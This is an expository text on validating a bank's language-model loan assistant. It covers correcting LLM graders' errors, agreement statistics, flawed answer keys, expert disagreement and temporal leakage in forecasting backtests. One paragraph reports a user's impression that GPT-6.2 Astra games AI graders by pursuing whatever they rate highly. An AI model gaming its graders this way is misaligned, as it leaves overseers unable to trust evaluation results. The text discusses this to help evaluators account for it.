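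Chen and colleagues propose measuring this damage by checking whether the text left after filtering contains enough correct information to answer the question. They also measure this separately for answers that contained enough before filtering. The second figure isolates the loss caused by the filter, because it excludes answers that were incomplete from the start, which filtering can't repair since it only deletes text.

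These measurements carry no guarantee. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) offers one for summaries. It calibrates a threshold for importance instead of truth, so that a summary keeps a document's important content at a chosen rate. The bank could try the same with the warnings and exceptions in its tariff. Someone would first have to label which of them a customer needs, and the labels would differ between a customer who wants to repay early and one who has missed an instalment.

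## Checking the grader when correctness is a matter of judgement

People can settle whether a loan defaulted by checking the bank's books, but a grader has to judge whether the loan assistant gave a good answer. The grader may be an adviser, an outside expert or another language model. It supplies the outcome yᵢ in every calibration formula and the labels used to set every conformal threshold. If the grader is wrong, the results are wrong too, so the bank has to validate the grader as well as the assistant.

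Language models came to be used as graders because human grading is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) dealt with open-ended questions that had no reference answer. Rule-based programs for marking such answers are hard to write, and the number of words an answer shares with a sample text is a poor measure of its quality. A language model used as a grader, often called an LLM judge, can pick the better of two answers or score a single answer. The number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Scoring avoids this growth, but scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

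*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) observes that people rarely examine how reliable language models are as judges. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), an article for risk managers, recommends that banks keep a separate validation file for the judge, containing the grading criteria, comparisons with expert reviews, tests of how easily the grades change, and a record of changes to the judge. Banks should also revalidate the assistant being graded when they change the judge model, since grades from before and after the change may not be comparable.

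### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Laboratory tests for disease also make mistakes, and epidemiologists have long corrected for them with two figures. For a grader that flags answers as wrong, these are:

- sensitivity, the share of wrong answers that it flags
- specificity, the share of right answers that it passes

To measure them, the bank has experts mark a sample of answers and compares their marks with the grader's flags. Let θ be the assistant's true error rate. Some flags fall on wrong answers and some on right ones, so

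flagged rate = sensitivity · θ + (1 − specificity) · (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to choose the expert-marked sample to narrow the interval.

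Suppose that the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and that it reads 1,000 of the assistant's answers. The table compares a month in which it flags 12% of them with a month in which it flags 6%:

| | 120 flags | 60 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated error rate | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| Estimated number of wrong answers | 93 | 13 |
| Wrong answers among the flags | 75 | 11 |
| Right answers among the flags | 45 | 49 |

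The number of flags halves, but the estimated error rate falls by six sevenths. In the second month, more than four in five flags are false alarms.

The second estimate is also fragile. It drops to zero if the specificity is 0.94 instead of 0.95, and below 0.94 the formula returns a negative error rate. A bank can seldom know the specificity that precisely. If the experts' sample contains 200 right answers and the grader passes 190, the true specificity could easily be three points higher or lower than 0.95. That uncertainty alone moves the estimate by about four points, so the error rate could be anything from zero to about 5%. To narrow the estimated error rate to one point either way, the experts would have to find and mark about 3,200 right answers.

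*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The denominator shrinks as the grader gets closer to flagging at random, and it is zero for a grader that does so.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on a large scale. GPT-5.4 judged 65,704 pairs of items, each pair taken from different reviews of the same scientific paper, as similar or not. On a check set of 164 pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The false-alarm rate for all 65,704 pairs is therefore estimated from three mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. The researchers allowed for this by randomly varying the sensitivity and specificity in 10,000 simulated repetitions.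 They also had to assume that the model's error rates were the same across all the pairs.

That assumption can fail at a bank without anyone noticing. If customers start asking more about hardship arrangements, on which the grader raises more false alarms, its overall specificity might fall from 0.95 to 0.92. The flagged rate would rise from 12% to about 14.7%, and the formula, with the old specificity, would give an error rate of 13% instead of 9.3%, even though the assistant's accuracy had not changed. One remedy is to measure the grader separately on each kind of question. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and has a version that lets those rates differ between groups of outputs.

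The grader's error rates can also change when the assistant changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, comments that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one user's impression, not a measurement. But if a new model's wrong answers are the kind that graders rate highly, a sensitivity measured on an older model's answers will overstate the share of the new model's errors that the grader catches.

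### Combining many machine grades with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the experts' marks more directly. The experts mark a random sample of the assistant's answers, and the machine grader marks both this sample and a much larger set. The estimated error rate is

θ̂ = ȳ + λ · (p_large − p_sample)

Here ȳ is the share of the sample that the experts mark wrong, p_sample is the share of the same answers that the grader flags, and p_large is the share it flags in the larger set. The original method sets λ = 1. A refinement called PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

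Suppose the experts find 18 wrong answers among 200, or 9%. The grader flags 26 of the same 200, or 13%, and 12% of another 5,000 answers. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.09 + (0.12 − 0.13), or 8%. The grader's lower rate on the larger set suggests that the 200 answers happened to include slightly more errors than the larger set, so the estimate is below the experts' 9%.

With λ = 0, the bank ignores the grader. When the larger set is very large, the estimate is most precise if λ equals the covariance between the experts' marks and the grader's flags, divided by the variance of the flags. For the grader above, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, this λ is about 0.6, and the estimate becomes 8.4%.

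If the assistant's true error rate is 9.3%, the options compare as follows:

| Basis of the estimate | Systematic error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 machine grades, uncorrected | 2.7 points too high | 0.5 points |
| 200 expert marks | None | 2.1 points |
| Both, with λ = 1 | None | 1.8 points |
| Both, with λ = 0.6 | None | 1.5 points |

The uncorrected machine grades look the most precise, and a report that gave only their standard error would be misleading.

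Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the grader to be equally good on every kind of question, as long as the experts mark a random sample of the answers the bank cares about. But the bank has to repeat the expert marking for every new version of the assistant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that the older correction can in principle reuse one set of expert marks for several models, if the grader's error rates are the same for all of them.

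### How much expert work a grader can save

The number of expert marks saved depends on the correlation ρ between the grader's flags and the experts' marks. With a very large number of machine grades, n expert marks give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) marks would without the grader. In the example, ρ² is 0.45, so 200 marks give the precision of about 360.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting its grades can cut the number of expert marks needed by more than half.

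Suppose the assistant gets 90 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the grader makes at least 90 mistakes, counting both the wrong answers it misses and the right answers it flags. If it catches 60 of the wrong answers, it misses 30, so it must flag at least 60 right ones. However many wrong answers it catches, it must flag at least as many right ones, so at least half of its flags are false. If its flags are better than random, ρ², the squared correlation between its marks and the experts' marks, is then below one half, and using the grader can at most double the value of each expert mark.

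Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments than the theorem allows. The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

A grader that is much better than the assistant can save far more expert marking. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, each expert mark in the example would be worth between six and seven marks without the grader. For questions about fees, a bank might achieve this by giving the grader the relevant page of the tariff, because checking a figure against a document is easier than finding the right document and answering from it. The bank has no equivalent page to give the grader for advice about whether to refinance.

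### Human-Calibrated Automated Testing

Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, who work at the software company H2O.ai and the bank Wells Fargo, propose a complete procedure for banks in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024). They designed it for assistants that look up passages in a fixed collection of documents and answer from them. The loan assistant could be one of these if it consults the tariff.

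They distrust LLM judges because a judge may be wrong about the same things as the model it assesses, and because banks must be able to explain how they reached a validation result. They use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.

The procedure starts by generating test questions. A program computes an embedding for each document, groups the documents into topics, and samples from every topic so that rare subjects, such as discontinued loans, appear in the test. A language model then writes questions about the sampled documents, some simple and some that require combining several passages.

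Next, the program scores the answers. For groundedness, which means that the documents support the answer, it compares each sentence aᵢ of the answer with each sentence cⱼ of the retrieved text:

groundedness = (1/k) · Σᵢ maxⱼ similarity(aᵢ, cⱼ)

Here k is the number of sentences in the answer. Completeness reverses the comparison and measures how closely the answer matches each sentence of the retrieved text. Other scores measure whether the passages and the answer are relevant to the question, and separate checks test for offensive language, bias and leaked personal data.

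These scores are easy to trace to individual sentences, but they can miss a wrong fee, as can the similarity score that Rehman and Yeh used to filter claims. For groundedness, Sudjianto and colleagues therefore also suggest a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. A second measure of completeness is meant to be the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one set of sentences into the other, but the simplified formula takes the average distance between all pairs of sentences. An answer that repeated the retrieved text word for word should have a distance of zero, but this formula would put it above zero if the text had several different sentences.

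Graders that use embeddings also need validation. *Relative Bias* (2025) notes that embedding-based scores are more reproducible than LLM judges' verdicts, but that both depend on the quality of the underlying model.

The final part links the scores to human judgement in two stages. People first label a sample of answers, and a regression converts each score into the probability that a person would find the answer acceptable. If people use several rating levels, an ordinal regression gives a probability for each level. A second labelled sample then sets a conformal threshold. Suppose the threshold for 90% confidence keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An answer with a 90% chance of being acceptable gets only the label "acceptable". An answer with a 55% chance keeps both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" and goes to a person for review.

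The 90% is an average over all answers, so it may not hold for those with a single label, which Sudjianto and colleagues read as a sign of high confidence. An answer that keeps both labels always counts as a success, because one of the two must be right. If 40% of answers keep both labels, the permitted 10% of errors all fall among the other 60%, and about one in six single labels could be wrong. The bank would have to measure the error rate of single labels separately.

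The paper illustrates the method with example plots but gives no figures for how closely its scores match human judgement. H2O.ai reissued it as a booklet in December 2024. Published tests of the whole procedure at a bank are hard to find. The method combines standard techniques, and stratified questions and separate calibration samples are sensible in any case, but how well all the parts work together on a real assistant is still an open question.

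### What an agreement figure means

In the best-known result on LLM judges, GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. This result comes from the 2023 study that introduced LLM judges, as *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) recounts. The human evaluators were saying which answers they preferred, which is a different task from finding the few wrong answers among many right ones.

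For an assistant that is usually right, a high agreement rate is easy to get. A grader that passed every answer would agree with the experts 90.7% of the time if the assistant's error rate were 9.3%, and it would never find an error. The grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would agree with them 93.6% of the time, which looks like a small improvement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that two graders would reach by chance if they flagged at their usual rates:

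κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0, and the other grader has 0.66. *ProactBench* (2026) pre-registered kappa as one of three statistics for checking GPT-5.4 as a judge against human raters, together with tables of which grades the judge and the raters confused.

The result also depends on which answers are checked. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a small judge model, with 8 billion parameters, that scored how badly a response hallucinated. When crowd workers compared pairs of responses, the majority agreed with the judge's ordering in 85% of pairs for one type of hallucination and in 100% for another. An expert then rescored 50 responses, and 45 of the expert's scores were within ten points of the judge's. But the judge had given 41 of those 50 responses at least 80 points, so the expert's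 check is good evidence that high scores were mostly deserved but provides little evidence about hallucinations the judge missed.

Fine scales suggest more precision than the judges have. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* cites a test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Comparison with human scores reduced its ten levels to three: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. The project therefore used a scale of 0, 1 and 2. A bank that set its pass mark at 8 on a ten-point scale might be relying on a distinction between 7 and 8 that the judge cannot make.

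Judges can also be too generous. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), an LLM judge and expert teachers assessed learning activities that different AI systems had designed. The judge gave every system nearly full marks on several criteria, and its scores for different systems differed by less than 7% of the scale. The teachers' numerical ratings were inconclusive too, but their written comments showed clearer differences. The scoring form may therefore be partly at fault, since neither the teachers nor the judge could use it to express what distinguished the activities.

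Developers can choose whether a judge errs towards strictness or leniency. *Dr-CiK* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting with retrieved documents, selected judges that either agreed with the human majority or were stricter. A strict judge suits the selection of test items because wrongly discarding one does little harm. If a bank used the same judge to measure its assistant's error rate, the estimate would be too high unless the bank corrected for the judge's lower specificity.

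### When the answer key is wrong

All these methods treat the experts' marks as the truth. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show how that can fail even in a field with definite answers. They collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. They regarded an LLM judge as an extra source of error, so they avoided using one by rewriting the problems so that each answer was a number or a sequence of numbers that a model could not easily guess.

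At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to get several of the problems wrong. Chandra and colleagues consulted the specialists and found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the corrections, the model's answers to all of these problems were right, and its final score with internet access was 49 out of 50. An automated analysis also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so the grading key had to accept more than one answer.

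Most of the apparent errors came from the grading, as in the month with 60 flags. An answer key that was good enough to grade last year's model may therefore not be good enough to grade this year's.

Experts' mistakes also distort estimates of a machine grader's accuracy. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the experts reject all 90 but also reject 3% of the right answers, or about 27. A perfect machine grader would reject the 90 and pass the 27. Its sensitivity measured against the experts would be only 77% (90 of 117), and the correction formula would then raise the estimated error rate from the true 9% to the experts' 11.7%.

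Rechecking disputed answers helps, as it did in physics. But if the bank rechecks only the answers its experts marked wrong, the measured error rate can only fall. It should also recheck a random sample of the answers they marked right.

### Judging research proposals

The physics specialists could settle their disputes by redoing a calculation. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied judgements of which of two AI safety research proposals is better, which no calculation can settle. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

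Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of colleagues from the other pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only when the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

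Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the benchmark's answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

The models did much worse, scoring from about 41% to 60%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, but it reached 60% only at its highest reasoning effort and scored 48% at low effort. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this because the 92 pairs involve only 50 proposals.

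Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although both they and the human raters had been instructed not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. A bank can check for both faults with little effort by grading the same answers again in a different order or with less context.

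A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the raters nor the models had enough time. The raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. More time might well have raised both scores. But a bank's reviewers would probably work just as fast, because they would have hundreds of answers to mark.

### When competent people disagree

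Disagreement among experts limits how good any grader can appear. Suppose that each pair of proposals has a right answer, and that every expert finds it independently with the same probability a. Two experts then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 77% implies that a is 0.87, so a perfect grader marked against a single expert would score only 87%. With agreement of 53%, a is 0.62 and the same grader would score only 62%. If there is no right answer, the idea of a perfect grader doesn't apply.

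The simplest response is to leave out the disputed cases. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes using at least three experts per item and excluding items from the main test if agreement is below 60%. The filters in *TASTE* have a similar effect. This makes the labels more reliable, but the result covers only the easier judgements. For example, if a bank dropped every question on which its advisers disagreed, its test would still include questions about fees but would lose most of the questions that ask for advice.

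Another approach is to replace graders' opinions with evidence of what people later did. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares research ideas from language models with the papers that a scientific community went on to publish. Nobody has to judge quality to make this comparison, but a match does not prove that an idea is good, and an idea that nobody pursued may have been valuable. The study therefore still needed expert graders to help interpret the gap between the two. Without knowing where the ideas came from, the experts judged the models' unmatched ideas less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers.

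A third approach keeps the disagreement and makes it the target. Huang and colleagues' definition of calibration for long answers already allows the correct score to be a distribution, and the ordinal regression of Sudjianto and colleagues produces a probability for each rating level. Suppose ten advisers read a reply that recommends lengthening a loan. Six call it good, three acceptable and one bad, so the target is q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A grader gives its own probabilities p for the three ratings, and the bank compares them with the opinion of an adviser chosen at random. For several possible ratings, the expected Brier score is

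expected score = (1 − Σ qₖ²) + Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

The first term, 0.54 here, is the advisers' disagreement, which no grader can reduce. The second term is the grader's own error. It is zero for a grader that predicts the 60/30/10 split and 0.26 for one that assigns "good" a probability of 1, even though the latter would get full marks under a majority vote.

This lets the bank distinguish a reply that all ten advisers call acceptable from one that half call good and half call bad, a difference that a majority vote or an average might hide. When the advisers are split, the bank could send the reply to a person or have the assistant set out both options.

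However, it needs many more marks. With ten advisers, the standard error of a 60% share is about 15 points, so the bank would have to pool many replies before it could judge the grader. The spread also reflects careless reading as well as real differences of opinion, which is why Baig and colleagues had their raters discuss the proposals before revising their scores. The spread depends on who sits on the panel too, since debt counsellors and the bank's own sales staff may well split differently on whether a customer should lengthen a loan.

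## Backtests on past events and past cases

A backtest does not need a grader when the outcome is on public record. Suppose a bank tells a language model to imagine that it is January 2024 and asks for the probability that unemployment will exceed 5% by the end of the year. The bank can compare the model's forecast with the unemployment figures that the statistics office has since published. With several hundred such questions, it can draw a calibration plot and calculate a Brier score, as it would for a model of loan defaults.

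But the model's training data may already contain the answer. A bank that backtests a default model chooses the data used to fit it, so it can hold back the year it wants to test. A language model's supplier trains it on web text up to a training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the training data. If the cutoff is later than the date the model is told to treat as the present, the training data may describe what happened next. The resulting inflation of the backtest score is called temporal leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that the test question itself need not appear in the training data. An article about layoffs in autumn 2024 is enough to help with the question about unemployment.

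### Telling the model to ignore what came later

The easiest defence is an instruction such as "use only information from before 2016", but it is unreliable. In 2025 Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model to recall past values of economic and financial series. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), the model often reproduced values from before its cutoff almost exactly. Neither masking identifying details nor telling the model to respect a historical date prevented this.

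*Fake Date Tests* (2026) describes a test for such recall in which several models received the same economic statistics, once with the true date and once with a false one. With the figures available on 15 November 2008, every model forecast lower values for every indicator when given the true date. Kimi-K2 referred to later events, such as the cycle of interest-rate cuts. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave no sign of later knowledge in its explanation, but its forecasts shifted too, so a validator can't rely on reading the explanations to detect recall.

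The comparison doesn't measure leakage alone, because a true date also carries legitimate information. With figures from May 2021, all the models gave a higher forecast for one indicator under the true date because that date implied the economy was recovering from the pandemic, as any forecaster at the time knew.

An instruction to ignore later events also works only if the model can tell which events came later. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested this with events from the twentieth century. They kept only the events that GPT-4.1 dated correctly, shuffled them, and asked the model to put them in order. It ordered two events correctly every time, five events in 45% of trials, ten in 10%, and twenty in none. Most of its long lists were roughly right, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for twenty events, but a roughly correct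 order is not enough to exclude everything after a given date. When the model had to select items that met a condition and then sort them, most failures came from the selection.

GPT-5 made no ordering errors at medium or high reasoning effort, so newer models may interpret the instruction correctly. But the experiments tested only whether models can date an event, not whether they can forecast as if it had never happened.

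### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

The usual check for leakage compares a model's score on events before its training cutoff with its score on later events. A large drop counts as a sign that the model had memorised the earlier outcomes. Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, applied this check to simulated trading in five large technology stocks. The figures are returns in percentage points above or below those of simply holding the five stocks:

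| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large, trained to exclude text after January 2020 | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

Benhenda concludes that the standard models have significant leakage. But results also fell by more than ten points for the last two strategies, which use no language model and so involve no memorization. With two periods and five stocks, it is hard to tell how much of the larger declines came from memorization.

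Researchers often do not report even basic precautions. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, reviewed 80 studies of trading systems built on language models and found that only 50 reported keeping their development and test periods in chronological order. This prevents leakage through the study's own data, but it does not help if the language model's training data cover both periods.

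### Skill, recency and leakage

Zhang and Stadie tested the before-and-after check on cases where leakage was impossible. They used ForecastBench, a collection of questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which records what the crowd of human forecasters predicted before each outcome. Their score is the crowd's squared error minus the model's:

s = (c − Y)² − (P − Y)²

Here c is the crowd's probability, P is the model's, and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If c is 0.6, P is 0.7 and the event happened, the score is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07.

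Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, then split each model's questions by date into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061, and would have failed the usual check even though they could not have memorised any of the outcomes. When all five models were scored on the same range of dates, the gaps all collapsed, which supports the documented cutoffs. If some models had secretly trained on later text, their gaps would probably have remained.

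The explanation is that a backtest score combines three components:

- Skill is the ability to forecast from the information available at the time, which is what the test is meant to measure.
- Recency is legitimate knowledge that varies with distance from the cutoff. A model trained up to December knows more about the political situation in January than in the following July.
- Leakage is knowledge of the outcome itself.

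Recency and leakage both depend on the cutoff, so a fall in the score after that date could come from either. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate them. Before the cutoff, what a tester observes is

observed error = honest error − leakage

where the honest error is the one the model would make with legitimate information only. Suppose a model's average squared error is 0.12 before the cutoff and 0.18 after it. All of these explanations fit:

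| Explanation | Honest error before the cutoff | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| The model knew more about the earlier period | 0.12 | 0 |
| The earlier questions were equally hard, but the model remembered some answers | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| The earlier questions were harder, and the model remembered many answers | 0.25 | 0.13 |

In principle, leakage could have lowered the error by anything from 0 to 0.88, since the measured error is 0.12 and a squared error cannot exceed 1. Adding more questions only makes the 0.12 more precise. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either. If the error is 0.18 in both periods, the error before the cutoff could have been 0.22 without leakage, which lowered it by 0.04.

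The proof applies to a model with fixed weights and no access to search. It assumes that leakage does not raise the average error and that outcomes after the cutoff cannot leak.

### Why a faint memory is enough

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie describe partial recall as a pull towards the truth. If H is the honest forecast and w is the share of the distance to the actual outcome that the leaked information covers, the model's forecast is

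P = (1 − w) · H + w · Y

The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, so the squared error shrinks by a factor of (1 − w)². With b = (H − Y)², the inflation on one question is

b − (1 − w)² · b = b · w(2 − w)

For example, imagine an event that happened although the model's honest forecast was 40%:

| w | Forecast | Squared error | Share of the maximum inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.36 | 0% |
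| 0.3 | 58% | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Half the leaked signal produces three quarters of the inflation. The formula also implies that leakage inflates the score most when the outcome was surprising. If the honest forecast had been 95%, b would be only 0.0025, and even perfect recall would hardly change the score. Banks particularly want to know how a model performs in an unexpected recession, but a backtest would be most inflated for such a recession if it was well reported.

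Zhang and Stadie checked the formula by planting leakage. They trained two copies of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on the same 95 million tokens, including invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's articles stated the outcomes. Both copies therefore gained the same recent background knowledge. They also varied the number of articles per question.

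The two copies scored the same when no articles stated the outcome. One such article reduced the squared error by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 articles, the reduction was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted most of this pattern but overstated the reduction on the hardest questions, where the model learned less from the articles. The formula also does not account for leaked information that misleads a model, and the experiment did not test that case because it used only true outcomes.

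### Two ways to measure leakage

Since testers cannot detect the leakage from the scores, they need information from outside the backtest, such as the model's training cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events move further from the training data, whereas memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. A sudden rise in error at that date therefore indicates leakage. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. It measures leakage only for events just before the cutoff, and it can miss some. The rise in error is smaller if the training data contains little about the final weeks, as it may, and because some outcomes that became official after the cutoff were practically settled before it.

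The other source is a control model that cannot have seen the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's error rises from 0.12 before its cutoff to 0.18 after it, while the control's error on the same questions rises from 0.17 to 0.21. Then

leakage = (0.18 − 0.12) − (0.21 − 0.17) = 0.02

and the adjusted error before the cutoff is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. This is a difference-in-differences estimate. The control may be worse overall, because only the changes matter, but its legitimate knowledge must vary with time in the same way. A very weak model knows little about any period, so its error may hardly change. With such a control, the calculation would attribute all 0.06 to leakage.

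In the planted experiment, the copy of the model that had read the outcomes showed a sudden jump of 0.052 at the right date, about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. One reason was that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which taught the model to lean towards "no" on later questions too, where this made its forecasts worse. A jump therefore shows that contamination affected the scores around the cutoff, but its size only roughly indicates how much the earlier scores were inflated.

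### What the measurements found on current models

Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump in DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 at each model's own cutoff, using two models with later cutoffs for comparison. They also compared Qwen3.5-35B and four other models with GPT-5, a control they had chosen before looking at the results. All five had seemed to do better before the cutoff, but no adjusted estimate was significantly above zero. When they replaced GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimate for Qwen3.5 rose to 0.055, as one would expect from an unsuitable control.

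These results don't rule out leakage. The tests could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model, and the misleading gaps in the first experiment were no larger than 0.061. The tests could therefore have missed leakage big enough to change a comparison between two models.

Zhang and Stadie did find one jump, which they call "a contamination footprint, not an accusation". ForecastBench keeps forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models made before the outcomes were known, so they are a clean control. Compared with those forecasts, GPT-5.5 had a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). That is about what a forecaster would gain by moving from 50% to 59% in the right direction on every question. The estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the comparison with the other two models gave a smaller, non-significant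 jump of 0.034.

The method also worked on programming problems, where other researchers had already documented contamination. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about nine percentage points higher on problems published just before their own cutoffs than their results on problems published just after would suggest. Neither model had a significant jump at any other date tested.

### Models trained only on old text

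Training a model only on text published up to a stated date can prevent leakage altogether. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve of these point-in-time models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and took about 2,000 GPU-hours to train.

The further training that teaches a model to follow instructions can also leak hindsight, because present-day people and models usually write the examples. Yan and colleagues had a current model turn documents from each year into questions and answers. A program then rejected any pair that used words from outside the document, apart from connecting words such as "and" or "which". A current model also judged which documents were worth using, so hindsight could still have influenced the choice of topics, though probably not much.

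Researchers can measure how much knowledge of the future affects a backtest by comparing models with different training cutoff dates. Yan and colleagues had their models classify 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. The clean test used the model from the year before each headline, while the contaminated test used the 2024 model for all of them. A one-standard-deviation change in the clean signal was associated with a difference of 0.28 percentage points in the next day's return, compared with 0.33 points for the contaminated signal. The 2024 model was only slightly better on general tests than the 2013 model, so better language skills probably do not explain the contaminated signal's stronger result.

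The effect depends on the task, though. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) used numerical representations of news texts to form share portfolios. Portfolios based on their date-limited models did nearly as well as those based on models without a date limit.

Kelly and colleagues trained larger models, with up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and argue that avoiding leakage costs very little ability. Their own results suggest that this depends on what one asks of the model:

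| Test | Dated model, 4 billion parameters | Gemma-3-4B, no date limit |
|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 72.2% | 76.0% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 63.0% | 79.0% |
| Easier school science questions (ARC-easy) | 54.4% | 81.8% |
| Average of all seven tests | 58.1% | 69.2% |

They attribute the remaining gap to scale, and their own smaller model did do worse, averaging 53.8%. But Gemma-3-4B is also a small model. On the exam questions in MMLU, where random guessing among four options would score 25%, Yan and colleagues measured 23.7% for their 2024 model and 23.1% for the instruction-tuned model by Kelly and colleagues.

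A bank therefore can't use these models in place of the one behind its loan assistant. It could use them to test whether a particular kind of backtest is vulnerable to leakage, which is close to what Yan and colleagues intend. Larger commercial models such as Pitinf-Large could in principle come closer to the ability of current models, but results from five stocks are weak evidence for that. Even a perfect point-in-time model would differ from the one the bank runs, so a good result for it would not validate the bank's model.

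### Forecasts made before the outcome

A live test avoids leakage without retraining a model. The tester asks the model about events that haven't happened yet, stores the answers, and scores them once the outcomes are known. The tester can also let the model search the web, which would be risky in a backtest because the search could return pages written after the outcome.

ForecastBench works this way for questions from prediction markets. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes two other benchmarks of this kind. FutureX uses questions in 25 categories to test systems that gather their own information, and LiveMacroEval has models predict economic figures before their official release.

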